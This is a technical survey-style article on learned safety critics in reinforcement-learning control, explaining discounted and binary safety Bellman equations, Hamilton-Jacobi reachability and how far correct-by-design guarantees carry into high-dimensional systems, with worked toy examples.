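# Correct-by-design safety critics in learning-based control, and whether their guarantees survive in high dimensions

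## What a safety critic is and what "correct by design" can mean

A safety critic is a learned function that takes a machine's state and a possible action and predicts whether the machine can still avoid failure afterwards. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error and some errors do damage, such as a walking robot falling over or a car hitting a wall. With a good critic, the controller can discard dangerous actions before trying them. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), an early paper to use the term, trained a critic in a setting where failures did no harm, then used it to restrict a controller that was learning new tasks. It reported substantially fewer falls and drops than earlier methods in tests on navigation, four-legged walking and handling an object with a five-fingered hand.

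Because a critic is learned, it can be wrong. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) proposed "correct-by-design" critics, trained on an equation whose solutions are all safe, apart from one useless exception. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum, whose state can be fully described with two numbers, while a humanoid robot's state takes dozens. Whether the guarantee holds for such large systems depends on exactly what it covers, which takes some definitions to explain.

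### Failing now and being bound to fail

An inverted pendulum is a rod hinged at its lower end, with a motor at the hinge to keep it from toppling. Its *state* is the list of numbers needed to describe it at one moment: the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. The length of that list is the *state dimension*, here two. The *action* is the motor's torque, which Castellano and colleagues limited to five values. The *dynamics* are the rule f that gives the next state from the current state and action. The *failure set* is the set of states the system must never enter, here every state in which the rod has tipped to the horizontal or past it.

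A *safety margin* g turns the failure set into a number for each state, positive outside the set and negative inside it. For the pendulum a natural choice is g = π/2 − |θ|, the angle left before the rod is horizontal. A margin of exactly zero counts as failure. (Papers differ on the sign, and in several of them a positive number means danger.)

A state with a positive margin lies outside the failure set but can still be unsafe, because failure may already be unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not failed yet, since it is touching nothing. But even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 125 metres to stop, and nothing the driver can do will prevent the crash. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), makes the same point with a drone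 flying towards an obstacle too fast to turn away.

An engineer therefore wants a set of states that the system never has to leave. A *control-invariant safe set* is a set of non-failure states within which some choice of actions can keep the system forever. Such sets are easy to find. For example, the states in which the car is parked short of the wall form one, because a parked car can stay parked. The *largest safe set*, which mathematicians also call the viability kernel, contains every state from which failure can be avoided forever. For the car facing the wall, it consists of all combinations of distance and speed in which the braking distance is shorter than the gap.

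A method is *sound* if it never classifies an unsafe state as safe, though it may classify safe states as unsafe. The parked cars are a sound answer, but a less useful one than the largest safe set. A method that classifies every state as unsafe is also sound, but a robot that follows it never moves. Hsu and colleagues recall milder cases from the early years of self-driving cars, when prototypes would take the off-ramp because they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. A claim of safety therefore also needs a measure of how much of the largest safe set the method leaves open.

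Safety critics differ in what they output. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues estimates the probability of a later failure, and their controller rejects any action whose estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. Other critics estimate the smallest safety margin the system will have from now on if it acts as well as it can. A *binary critic* outputs only 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe.

The component that acts on the prediction is a *safety filter*, which runs alongside the controller and replaces or corrects any action judged unsafe. Hsu and colleagues show that if we knew the largest safe set, we could build a perfect filter, which would override an action only when it would take the system out of that set. The rest of the controller could then ignore safety without losing any performance that could be achieved safely. They add that nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical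 interest.

### The equation behind the critic

"For ever" is an awkward requirement, because no one can check infinitely many future steps. The way round it is to replace the yes-or-no question with a number whose sign gives the answer, a device that Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, trace to the theory of pursuit games. Let V(s) be the smallest margin that the system will ever meet, starting from state s and choosing its actions as well as possible. If V(s) is positive, failure is avoidable for ever. This function satisfies the undiscounted safety Bellman equation:

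$$V(s) = \min\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a)) \,\}$$

In words, the worst margin from here on is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin from the next state on, given the best available action. The corresponding critic, which takes the action as an input, is Q(s, a) = min{g(s), V(f(s, a))}. Where wind, wear or model errors matter, the equation includes a second player, a disturbance that always takes its worst-case value within stated bounds.

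As an example of how the equation works, suppose a toy car is d cells from the wall and moves v cells per time step. Before each move, the driver can change the speed by one or leave it unchanged. The margin is d, and the first guess is that V equals the margin, so the state d = 3, v = 3 starts with a value of 3. Each update applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state at once. In the first update, the best action from this state is to brake to speed 2, which leaves the car one cell from the wall, so the value drops to 1. In the second, the value drops to 0, because braking to speed 1 from one cell away still brings the car to the wall. It therefore takes two updates to find that the car can't avoid the wall from the original state. Over all states, the updates settle at V = d − v(v − 1)/2, and the largest safe set consists of the states where V is positive.

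The *Bellman operator* updates the value at one state from the values at the next states. A *fixed point* is a function that the operator leaves unchanged, so it solves the equation exactly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which aims to collect reward and counts future reward for less than present reward, the operator is a *contraction*. This means that, for some fixed number β below 1, one update of any two functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most β times its previous size. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates lead to it from any starting function. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives a network in training a single well-defined target.

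The undiscounted safety operator is not a contraction. For the pendulum, the margin is never lower than −π/2, about −1.57. If a function equals −2 at every state, the update takes the smaller of the margin and −2, which is always −2, so the function is a fixed point. The constant −3 is a fixed point for the same reason, so the update does not shrink the gap of 1 between the two functions. Both functions imply that failure is unavoidable from every state, including upright and at rest.

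Starting from the margin itself, as in the toy car, avoids these false solutions because the values can only fall, and they converge to the highest fixed point, which is the true one. A neural network starts from random weights, so it lacks this protection. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, restored the contraction with a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight given to the future. Castellano and colleagues kept the undiscounted equation and proved that, with binary values, every solution except "everything is unsafe" defines a control-invariant safe set.

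### What an exact answer costs

For small systems, V can be computed directly instead of learned. The standard method, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, lays a grid over the state space, stores one value per grid point and works backwards in time until the values converge. It is named after the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which the Bellman equation becomes in continuous time. The method handles general nonlinear dynamics, safe sets of any shape and worst-case disturbances. The result is exact only up to the grid spacing, so states near the boundary of the safe set can be misclassified. A finer grid narrows the band where this can happen.

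The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With 100 points per axis, a two-dimensional system needs 10^4 points, a six-dimensional one 10^12 and a ten-dimensional one 10^20. At four bytes per point, these grids take up 40 kilobytes, 4 terabytes and 400 million terabytes.

Faster hardware has helped only in low dimensions. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a four-dimensional pursuit problem with roughly a million cells in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, fast enough to recompute the safe set while the robot is moving. In earlier work, such a computation typically took minutes to hours and was done before the robot set off. At the same rate per cell, 10^12 cells would take nearly five hours and 10^20 cells about 55,000 years.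 The true figures would be higher because each cell takes more work as the dimension grows. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of the grid method at six dimensions, as do Hsu and colleagues, although some larger systems can be split into parts small enough for a grid. The survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert also lists learned value functions for systems with as many as 112 state variables, most of them laser range readings. Beyond six dimensions, learning is often the only method available, and there is seldom an exact answer to check it against.

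This is why the pendulum appears so often. Its true safe set takes seconds to compute and can be plotted in two dimensions, angle against angular velocity, whereas no comparable plot exists for a humanoid. For each of several torques, Castellano and colleagues computed the true safe set with a Hamilton-Jacobi toolbox, shaded it, and drew the region their network classified as safe on top. Any state wrongly classified as safe would appear outside the shaded area.

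### Four things a guarantee can be about

The phrase "correct by design" could describe any of four things, and a guarantee about one does not carry over to the next without further evidence.

The *equation level* concerns functions that satisfy an equation exactly at every state. The theorem of Castellano and colleagues and the theorem that a contraction has one fixed point are both results at this level. Their proofs do not depend on the state dimension, so in this narrow sense the guarantee holds in high dimensions.

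The *network level* concerns the function that training produced. Training uses a finite number of states, and the network may output anything between them. The algorithm of Castellano and colleagues retrains the network until it agrees with the equation on every transition collected so far. This is a demanding standard for a data set, but it guarantees nothing about the states that the data missed. Their criticism of discounted critics, that "approximately safe sets are not, by design, safe", applies to any trained network, including their own.

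A single wrong label can be enough to let a safety filter allow a crash. Suppose a network has learned the toy car's safe set perfectly, except that it labels the state d = 3, v = 3 safe. A car six cells from the wall at speed 3 is safe because it can still brake in time. But a filter built on this network also lets the car keep its speed, because the next state is labeled safe. One step later the car is three cells from the wall at speed 3, and it will hit the wall whatever action it takes.

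Lee and colleagues quote a standard bound on how far small errors can spread. If each update of a contraction misses by at most δ at every state, and the choice of actions adds no error, then the value of the resulting controller is eventually off by at most 2βδ/(1 − β)². With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.04 for β = 0.5 but 198 for β = 0.99, which is uninformative for a pendulum whose margins lie between −1.57 and 1.57. The bound also requires δ to hold at every state, which sampling cannot establish. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also distinguish methods whose constraints hold by construction from learned functions that meet them only at sampled states and so need separate verification. Such verification often targets barrier certificates, which are functions whose zero level provably separates the reachable states from the failure set.

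The *model level* concerns whether a simulated system, driven by the network and any filter around it, stays out of the failure set. The network's errors do no harm in regions the system never visits. Even a network that is unreliable everywhere can be used if a check catches its mistakes. Hsu and colleagues state that filters built on neural critics alone come with no guarantees. They describe an alternative that treats the learned controller as untrusted. Before each action, the filter uses the model to predict whether a fallback controller could still bring the system into a small region already known to be safe. If not, the fallback takes over. The proof then depends on the model and the small region, and the network affects only how often the filter intervenes.

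The last level is the *machine level*, the physical robot with its worn gears, late sensor readings and unmodelled floor. Most work on safety filters assumes that the controller knows the state perfectly, as Rober, Rose and How (2026) point out in *GUARDIAN*. Their example is a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. Earlier analyses, which assumed clean images, had guaranteed that its controller would keep it on the runway from most starting positions under normal conditions. Slight, deliberately chosen changes to the camera image were enough to steer it off. Hsu and colleagues regard every guarantee as conditional on a stated set of operating conditions. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, a thesis on putting this theory onto robots, writes that practitioners use very little of it and that the safety margins they do use are typically empirical or rules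 of thumb.

The theorem doesn't need a grid, but in high dimensions it is hard to verify that a particular network satisfies the theorem's conditions at every state. Unless some structure in the network or the system allows a shortcut, the number of cells to check grows exponentially with dimension, which is the same problem that rules out the exact computation.

Researchers approach that gap in several ways. Some use discounted critics, which change the equation so that it has a single solution. Others use binary critics, which keep the equation and restrict the values. A third group tries to prove properties of the network after training. Others don't prove anything about the network, but check its actions against a model at run time or put it on a real robot and count the failures.

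## Discounted safety critics and the bias they introduce

The discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues has none of the false solutions that a network can get stuck on when trained on the undiscounted equation. Much later work builds on it, including *λ-Reachability*, whose critics protect humanoid robots, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which adds a worst-case disturbance. However, discounting introduces a bias, so the solution can classify a state as safe when failure from it is unavoidable.

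### What a contraction gives

The discounted safety Bellman equation mixes the margin now with the old undiscounted update:

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V_\gamma(f(s,a)) \,\}$$

Setting the discount factor γ to 1 gives back the undiscounted equation.

The update is a contraction because it shrinks the gap between any two functions by at least a factor of γ. If two functions differ by at most 1 at every state, choosing the best action cannot widen the gap. Taking the smaller of the result and g(s) cannot widen it either, since g(s) is the same for both. Multiplying by γ then reduces the gap to at most γ. The constants −2 and −3, which both solved the undiscounted equation, no longer solve this one. For the upright pendulum, where the margin is about 1.57, one update with γ = 0.9 turns them into −1.64 and −2.54, and further updates make them converge.

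Since the starting function no longer matters, an engineer can use the solution for one system as the first guess for a similar one. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues pointed out this benefit for their earlier discounted equation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018).

A larger benefit is that ordinary reinforcement learning now applies. Q-learning, one of its standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step from s to a new state s′, it moves the estimate slightly towards a target, here (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max Q(s′, a′)}. It needs only a record of what happened, not a model of the machine. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues proved in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this procedure converges with probability 1 for a closely related equation.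 The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, endless exploration of all of them, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. It does not extend to neural networks, although a network can train on the same target.

An engineer with a large robot can accept a good deal of bias, because an exact equation is little help if training cannot find its solution. Ganai and colleagues list the half-cheetah among the systems on which Fisac and colleagues tested their critic. This simulated running robot has 18 state variables, three times the practical limit of a grid.

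### How a doomed state gets a positive score

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the episode continues at each step. The episode ends with probability 1 − γ, regardless of what the machine does, and then only the margins encountered so far count. A machine heading for a crash therefore has some chance of being counted as surviving because the episode ends before the crash.

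Take a machine that has no choice of action and whose margins are 1, then 0.5, then −0.1 for ever. Its true value is −0.1 from the start, because failure is certain. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values follow by working backwards:

- The failed state scores −0.1.
- The state before it scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.04.
- The first state scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.04) = +0.064.

The critic therefore classifies the first state as safe. If we treat the discount as a chance of stopping at each step, the episode ends at once in 10% of cases, with a score of 1, and one step later in another 9%, with a score of 0.5. In the remaining 81% the machine fails and scores −0.1. The average is 0.064, which is positive only because of the 19% chance of an early stop. The real machine has no such chance and always fails. With γ = 0.99 the first state scores about −0.083, and the critic correctly classifies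 it as unsafe. The score changes sign at about γ = 0.94.

The discounted value is at least the true value V at every state. V is the lowest margin from now on, so it is never higher than the current margin g. One discounted update of V gives (1 − γ)g + γV, which is therefore at least V. Raising a function at any state never lowers its update, so further updates stay at or above V, and so does the discounted solution they converge to.

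The critic therefore marks every safe state as safe but may also include doomed ones, so it is not guaranteed to be sound. The set it marks as safe need not be control-invariant either. In the example, the machine moves from a state that scores 0.064 to one that scores −0.04, and by the time the critic flags the danger, no action can prevent failure. Castellano and colleagues objected to approximately safe sets because of this fault.

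The longer failure can be delayed, the closer γ must be to 1. If the margin stays at 1 for n steps and then drops to −0.1 for good, the critic's value at the first state is 1 − 1.1γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 this is positive from n = 10 onwards, so the critic wrongly labels the state safe. With γ = 0.999 the same error starts at n = 96. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, those are delays of 0.2 and 1.9 seconds. The error also depends on the margin an engineer assigns inside the failure set, even though that number doesn't affect whether the machine can stay out of the set. If the final margin is −1 instead of −0.1, the critic with γ = 0.99 is right up to n = 68.

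### Thresholds and larger discount factors

A common fix is to require a score above a positive threshold instead of above zero. A threshold of 0.07 would reject the first state in the example. More generally, suppose that no margin exceeds G and that from every doomed state the machine fails within N steps, whatever it does. Then no doomed state scores above G(1 − γᴺ), and setting the threshold there makes the exact solution sound.

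The threshold makes the safe set smaller. With G = 1, N = 50 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.4. The discounted value never exceeds the current margin, so the filter must reject every state with a margin of 0.4 or less, including states where the machine could stay indefinitely. With γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to about 0.05.

There may also be no such N. For example, a pendulum's motor may be able to hold the rod still only up to a certain angle. If the rod is at rest slightly beyond that angle, it will fall even at full torque, but the closer it is to the angle, the longer the fall takes. So for any N, there are states from which failure is unavoidable but takes longer than N. A threshold can confine the errors to a thin band of such states, but it cannot remove them all.

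The other repair is to move γ towards 1, which makes the discounted value converge to the true one but weakens the contraction that justified the discount. Guaranteeing that the initial error shrinks a hundredfold takes 44 updates with γ = 0.9, 459 with γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 with γ = 0.9999. The bound on accumulated network error also grows, by a factor of about 110 between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. Lee and colleagues describe a choice between stability and accuracy. In practice, researchers often start with a low γ and raise it slowly during training. Hsu and colleagues found that networks trained this way came close to the true set, apart from some errors near its boundary.

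### When the machine must also arrive somewhere

The direction of the bias depends on the question. In a *reach-avoid* problem, the machine must reach a target without failing on the way. Let ℓ(s) be a second margin, positive inside the target and negative outside. With positive values meaning success, the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues becomes:

$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{\ell(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \min\{\, g(s),\ \max\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V_\gamma(f(s,a))\} \,\}$$

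Stopping an episode early counts against the machine in a reach-avoid problem, because it has usually not reached its target yet, but counts in its favour in a pure avoidance problem, because it has not crashed yet. Hsu and colleagues proved that, for every γ below 1, every state the discounted reach-avoid equation marks as a success belongs to the true reach-avoid set. The marked set grows towards the true one as γ rises.

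This suggests a way around the bias. An engineer can ask whether a car can stop before the wall, rather than whether it can avoid the wall forever, and the discounted answer will then err towards caution. But the engineer must already know a target in which the machine can remain safe, and the method excludes safe states from which the machine cannot reach that target.

The theorem applies to the exact solution, but the trained networks made the error it rules out. Hsu and colleagues ran the learned controller from many starting states and looked for false successes, where the network had predicted success but the controller failed. The false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a car with three state variables, 20% for a lunar lander with six, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars, also with six. Some of these failures may be due to a poor controller rather than a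 state from which success was impossible, but in either case a filter that relied on the network's score would have let the machine continue.

### Critics that predict probabilities and costs

Many safety critics count failures instead of using the margin. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues estimates a discounted probability of failure, which weights the probability of a failure n steps ahead by γⁿ. Recovery RL, a later method, uses a similar estimate to determine when to switch to a separate recovery controller.

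Ganai and colleagues note that an expected worst margin is of little use for strict limits in a random environment, because most states then carry some chance of failure. A failure probability makes more sense there because it measures that chance, but discounting distorts it. With γ = 0.99, a certain failure 200 steps away counts as 0.13, the same as a 13% chance of failing now, and a controller with a threshold of 0.2 would accept both. Ganai and colleagues also describe an undiscounted version, which gives the actual probability of ever failing. Its equation has the same problem as the undiscounted margin equation, because a function that equals 1 everywhere, meaning certain failure from every state, also satisfies it.

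A critic of *expected cost* estimates the discounted sum of penalties the controller will incur. The controller then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Ganai and colleagues object that a positive limit permits some violations by definition, so the method cannot enforce a rule that must hold at every state. Choosing the limit also requires tuning or prior knowledge of the task.

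*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to improve such critics. Earlier "conservative" critics inflate all their cost estimates to avoid underestimating danger. This tends to flatten the estimates, so they no longer show which direction is safer. The Uncertain Safety Critic instead raises the estimates mainly where the network is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. In one navigation task, the error in the slope of its cost estimates was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for a standard critic.

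The effect on safety was smaller. In that task, the average cost per episode fell from 5.65 with a standard critic to 5.05 with the new one, still slightly over the limit of 5.0. The new critic kept the average cost within the limit in two of the six tasks. Bethell and colleagues report a reduction in violations of about 40%. In the task where they give a comparable figure, the baseline is a controller with no safety critic. Its cost was 9.50, compared with 6.01 for the new critic, and the standard critic did slightly better at 5.96. These gains are useful for a controller that may fail occasionally, but they do not show from which states failure is avoidable.

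Adding up costs can also give the wrong behaviour even when the designer wants no failures. Hsu and colleagues trained a simulated particle to reach a box without touching obstacles, using a discounted sum of rewards and penalties. The learned success region was reasonable with a collision penalty of 1 but not with 0.1. With two thin obstacles, controllers trained on the sum failed to steer round them from the central region, whereas the reach-avoid equation gave mostly correct results. Taking the minimum over time captures the requirement directly, which is a good reason to keep it and look for a better way to discount.

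### Discounting without changing the sign

In January 2026, *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* acknowledged that the approach of Fisac and colleagues scales to higher dimensions but criticised it for inserting the discount ad hoc. Akametalu and colleagues had considered and rejected the obvious alternative in 2018, which is to multiply each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time. A critic estimates the lowest margin ahead, and shrinking a positive margin makes it lower, so the distant future would count for more instead of less.

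They solved this by measuring every margin down from the largest possible one, L, and multiplying the difference by γ. The one-step equation is V(s) = min{g(s), (1 − γ)L + γ max V(f(s, a))}. It is a contraction, but it has the same bias towards rating unsafe states as safe. In the example with margins 1, 0.5 and −0.1, taking L = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first state scores +0.109, which is higher than under the equation of Fisac and colleagues.

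El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, returned in July 2026 to the option that Akametalu and colleagues had rejected. Their reason was that multiplying a number by a positive factor never changes its sign. For avoidance, a one-step version of their equation is:

$$V(s) = \min\{\, g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(f(s,a)) \,\}$$

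The full version works in continuous time and takes the lowest discounted margin along the path between consecutive updates. In the example with γ = 0.9, the three states score −0.081, −0.09 and −0.1, so the critic correctly classifies all three as bound to fail.

El-Hajj and colleagues assumed continuous states and known dynamics without disturbances. They proved that the operator is a contraction and that its unique fixed point is the discounted value function that solves the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The sign of that function gives the exact reachable set for any discount rate. They gave proofs for reaching a target and stated that the same arguments apply to avoidance.

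The old objection still applies when the machine must stay safe forever. Along a safe path the margin is bounded, so its discounted value shrinks towards zero, and the infimum of the discounted margin is exactly zero. Every safe state therefore scores 0, and every doomed state scores below 0, but only slightly if failure is far off. With γ = 0.9, a margin of 1 for 50 steps followed by −0.1 permanently gives a score of about −0.0005. The exact solution separates this state from the safe ones, but a network with an error of 0.001 may not. The equation is no longer biased, but the network must be very accurate to detect distant failures.

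El-Hajj and colleagues ran small experiments on a point with controllable acceleration, which has two state variables, and a car with constant speed and a limited turning rate, which has three. Training used 16,384 states at each of 200,000 steps, or more than three billion samples. The point can reach its target from anywhere, so there was no boundary to check. For the car, the learned boundary closely matched one from a standard grid solver, but they show this only in plots and give no misclassification rate. The car test was also mild, because at that speed and turning rate a car that cannot avoid the obstacle hits it within about a second. They add that nobody has proved that training a network with this operator converges, because fitting the network after each update may destroy the contraction.

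Lee and colleagues avoid discounting by limiting the question to a fixed period. They divide the period into time slices and work backwards from the end. Where Fisac and colleagues mix in the margin now, they mix in the value at the following slice, which they have already computed:

$$V(s,t) = \min\{\, g(s),\ (1-\beta)\,V(s,t+\Delta) + \beta \max_a V(s',t) \,\}$$

Here s′ is the state a short time later and Δ is the length of a slice. The weight β is below 1 and depends only on the two step sizes, so the update for each slice is a contraction. They proved that the result converges to the undiscounted value as both step sizes shrink, and they report competitive results with networks on a quadrotor with 13 state variables and a benchmark with 40. But the result covers only the chosen period, so a car that will hit the wall in six seconds counts as safe over a five-second period.

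### Combining safety with the task

A safety critic usually sits beside a controller that has learned its task separately. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, published in October, merged the two. Leaving out random effects and the adversarial disturbance that they include, their equation is:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r(s,a), g(s)\} + \gamma \min\{\, r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),\ Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi(s,a) \,\}$$

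Here r is the task reward, and the last term is the discounted safety value of the controller π that always takes the action with the highest Q. However large an action's reward, its score cannot rise far above the safety value.

The operator is a contraction when the safety value is held fixed. But in training, Q and the safety value change together, and a tiny change in Q can switch the controller to a different action and make its safety value jump. Rao and colleagues therefore let the safety critic learn much faster than the joint critic and analysed the pair as a two-speed process. For finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, they proved that once learning comes close enough to values whose best actions are all safe, it stays close and approaches them. Under further conditions, learning converges to the best task performance that any safe controller can achieve.

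The proof assumes that for every action that could take the system out of the largest safe set, the learned safety value is clearly negative under some disturbance. Discounting can break this condition. Suppose a safe state with margin 1 has an action that leads to the first state of the example. With γ = 0.9, that action has a safety value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064, or about +0.16, although it leads to certain failure. With γ = 0.99, the value is about −0.07 and the condition holds. The theorem therefore assumes that γ is high enough for the bias not to matter.

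The proof of best performance also requires the engineer to multiply the safety margin by a constant large enough that the cap never limits a safe action. If the reward is at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and the smallest safety value under any of the safe controllers is 0.1, the constant is 1,010. It grows without limit as that smallest value approaches zero. Rao and colleagues warn that this scaling can make training numerically unstable, and in practice they tune the constant by hand.

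For larger systems, JointSAC replaces the tables with neural networks. It was tested on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. Each task had 1,500 runs, 300 from each of five separately trained controllers. The average safety cost per run was 0.00 to two decimal places in seven tasks and between 0.01 and 0.03 in the other four. A separate safety filter also scored 0.00 in seven tasks but reached 0.35 and 0.21 on two walking tasks. JointSAC's advantage in reward was often larger. On the one-legged hopper, for example, it earned about 3,267, compared with 1,170 for the filter.

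Rao and colleagues call these violations "near-zero". The highest average, 0.03 on the hopper, amounts to roughly 45 units of cost over 1,500 runs, whereas the theorem for finite tables guarantees no violations. They explain that the neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee that a system starting in the safe set will stay there.

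## The binary safety critic and its theorem

Discounting gives an equation that training can solve, at the price of some bias. Castellano and colleagues thought this a bad trade for safety, because an approximately safe set need not be safe. Nor did a threshold satisfy them, since no simple rule links a safe one to the discount factor. (The bound G(1 − γᴺ) does link them, but only for an engineer who knows how long a doomed system can take to fail.)

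Castellano and colleagues proposed learning from the undiscounted equation instead. Chen and colleagues consider this equation unsuitable as a direct source of learning targets because its operator is not a contraction. Castellano and colleagues accepted that the equation has many solutions, and set out to show that the result is safe for almost any solution that training settles on.

### A critic with two values

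Let i(s) be 1 if the state s is in the failure set and 0 if it is not, and let s′ be the state that follows when the system takes action a in s. The binary Bellman equation is:

$$b(s,a) = i(s) + (1 - i(s))\,\min_{a'} b(s',a')$$

An action is unsafe, with a value of 1, if the system has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The factor 1 − i(s) only keeps the sum from reaching 2. The equation is the undiscounted safety equation with a yes-or-no signal in place of the margin, and it takes a minimum over actions instead of a maximum because a high value now means danger. The states can be continuous, but the number of actions must be finite and the dynamics must be deterministic.

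The idea of treating safety as yes-or-no came from the same group's earlier paper, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), which argued that finding the safe actions is a separate and easier problem than finding the best one. Its simplest example is a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally do damage. The learner tries machines at random and drops any that does damage, so it never drops a safe one. A machine that does damage one time in ten lasts ten tries on average. With ten machines, three of them at least that dangerous, the paper's bound implies that the learner finds all three within about 127 tries on average. Finding the machine that pays best has no such end point, because the learner's estimate of a machine's average payout can always be wrong.

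The same four researchers extended this to sequences of decisions in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021). Its critic takes the values 0 and minus infinity. Adding minus infinity to a plan's expected reward rules the plan out, however high that reward is. The 2024 critic also takes two values, 0 and 1, but handles continuous states.

### Why every useful solution is safe

Suppose a function b with values 0 and 1 satisfies the equation for every state and action. Let C be the set of states where b is 0 for at least one action. The theorem is that C is either empty or a control-invariant safe set, and it follows from the equation alone.

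1. If b equals 1 everywhere, the right-hand side is i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × 1, which is 1. So "everything is unsafe" is a solution, and its C is empty.
2. If b is any other solution, C contains at least one state. Take a state s in C and an action a with b(s, a) = 0. Neither term on the right can be negative, so both must be 0. The first term is i(s), so s is not a failure state.
3. With i(s) = 0, the second term is just the minimum of b over the actions available in s′. Since it is 0, s′ has an action with the value 0 and therefore lies in C as well. The same argument applies from s′ onwards, so the system can stay in C for ever and never fails.
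4. Now take a state s outside C that has not failed. All its actions have the value 1, and i(s) = 0, so the equation makes every action in s′ unsafe too, whichever action led there. No action takes the system from s into C.

The argument for staying in C holds for any action with value 0, so a controller can choose freely among the actions that the critic allows, which is what a safety filter needs. Castellano and colleagues state the result about entering C for all states outside it, but their proof excludes failure states. This omission is harmless because an episode ends as soon as the system fails.

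The proof depends less on the two values than the paper's emphasis suggests. For any solution V of the undiscounted equation with ordinary margins, if V(s) is positive, then the margin at s is positive and some action leads to a state where V is also positive. So the states with positive V also form a control-invariant safe set, although it can be empty, as it is for the constant solutions V = −2 and V = −3.

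Using two values does help in training. All the useless constants reduce to one. The learner needs to know only whether the system failed, not how far it was from failing, which could be hard to define for a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen. The network's output only has to fall on the right side of one half, so an error of 0.1 usually doesn't change the classification. With margins, the same error can make the critic classify a doomed state as safe wherever the true value is close to zero.

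### Solutions smaller than the largest safe set

A machine with three working states shows how several solutions can coexist. In state 1 it can stay or move to state 2. In state 2 it can stay or move to state 3. From state 3 it always fails. The largest safe set is therefore {1, 2}, but the equation has other solutions:

| States marked safe | Solution? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | the machine can stay in either state |
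| 1 only | yes | it can stay in 1, and cannot get there from 2 |
| 2 only | no | it can move from 1 to 2, so 1 would have to be safe too |
| 1, 2 and 3 | no | state 3 leads only to failure |
| none | yes | this is "everything is unsafe" |

The solution {1} marks staying in state 2 as unsafe because staying leads back to state 2, where it marks every action as unsafe. This reasoning is circular, but the solution still satisfies the equation. A discount factor would break the circularity, because each return to state 2 would count for less.

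Castellano and colleagues call the sets in their theorem "maximal", but their corollary does not prove that these are the largest safe sets. Under the corollary, part of a solution's safe set cannot be a solution by itself if the system can enter that part from the rest of the set. This excludes {2}, since the machine can enter state 2 from state 1, but it does not exclude {1}, which is half the size of the largest safe set.

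The equation has many such solutions for the toy car from the first section. Suppose the car cannot reverse and a critic treats the wall as four cells nearer than it is. The car can stop before this imaginary wall from any state the critic accepts, and a car already past it can never get back in front of it. So this critic solves the equation exactly, and so does one that moves the wall five or fifty cells nearer.

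Adding dimensions can greatly increase the number of solutions. A system made of ten separate copies of the three-state machine, which fails as soon as one copy does, has at least 1,024 useful solutions, because each copy can use either {1, 2} or {1}. The largest solution accepts 1,024 combinations of states and the smallest accepts one. With forty copies, the smallest still accepts only one combination, while the largest accepts about a trillion. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) describes similar growth for the ordinary Bellman equations of control, where the number of solutions can rise exponentially with the state dimension and only one of them makes the system stable. By contrast, none of the binary safety equation's solutions is dangerous, but a critic that accepts so few combinations would leave a robot almost nothing to do.

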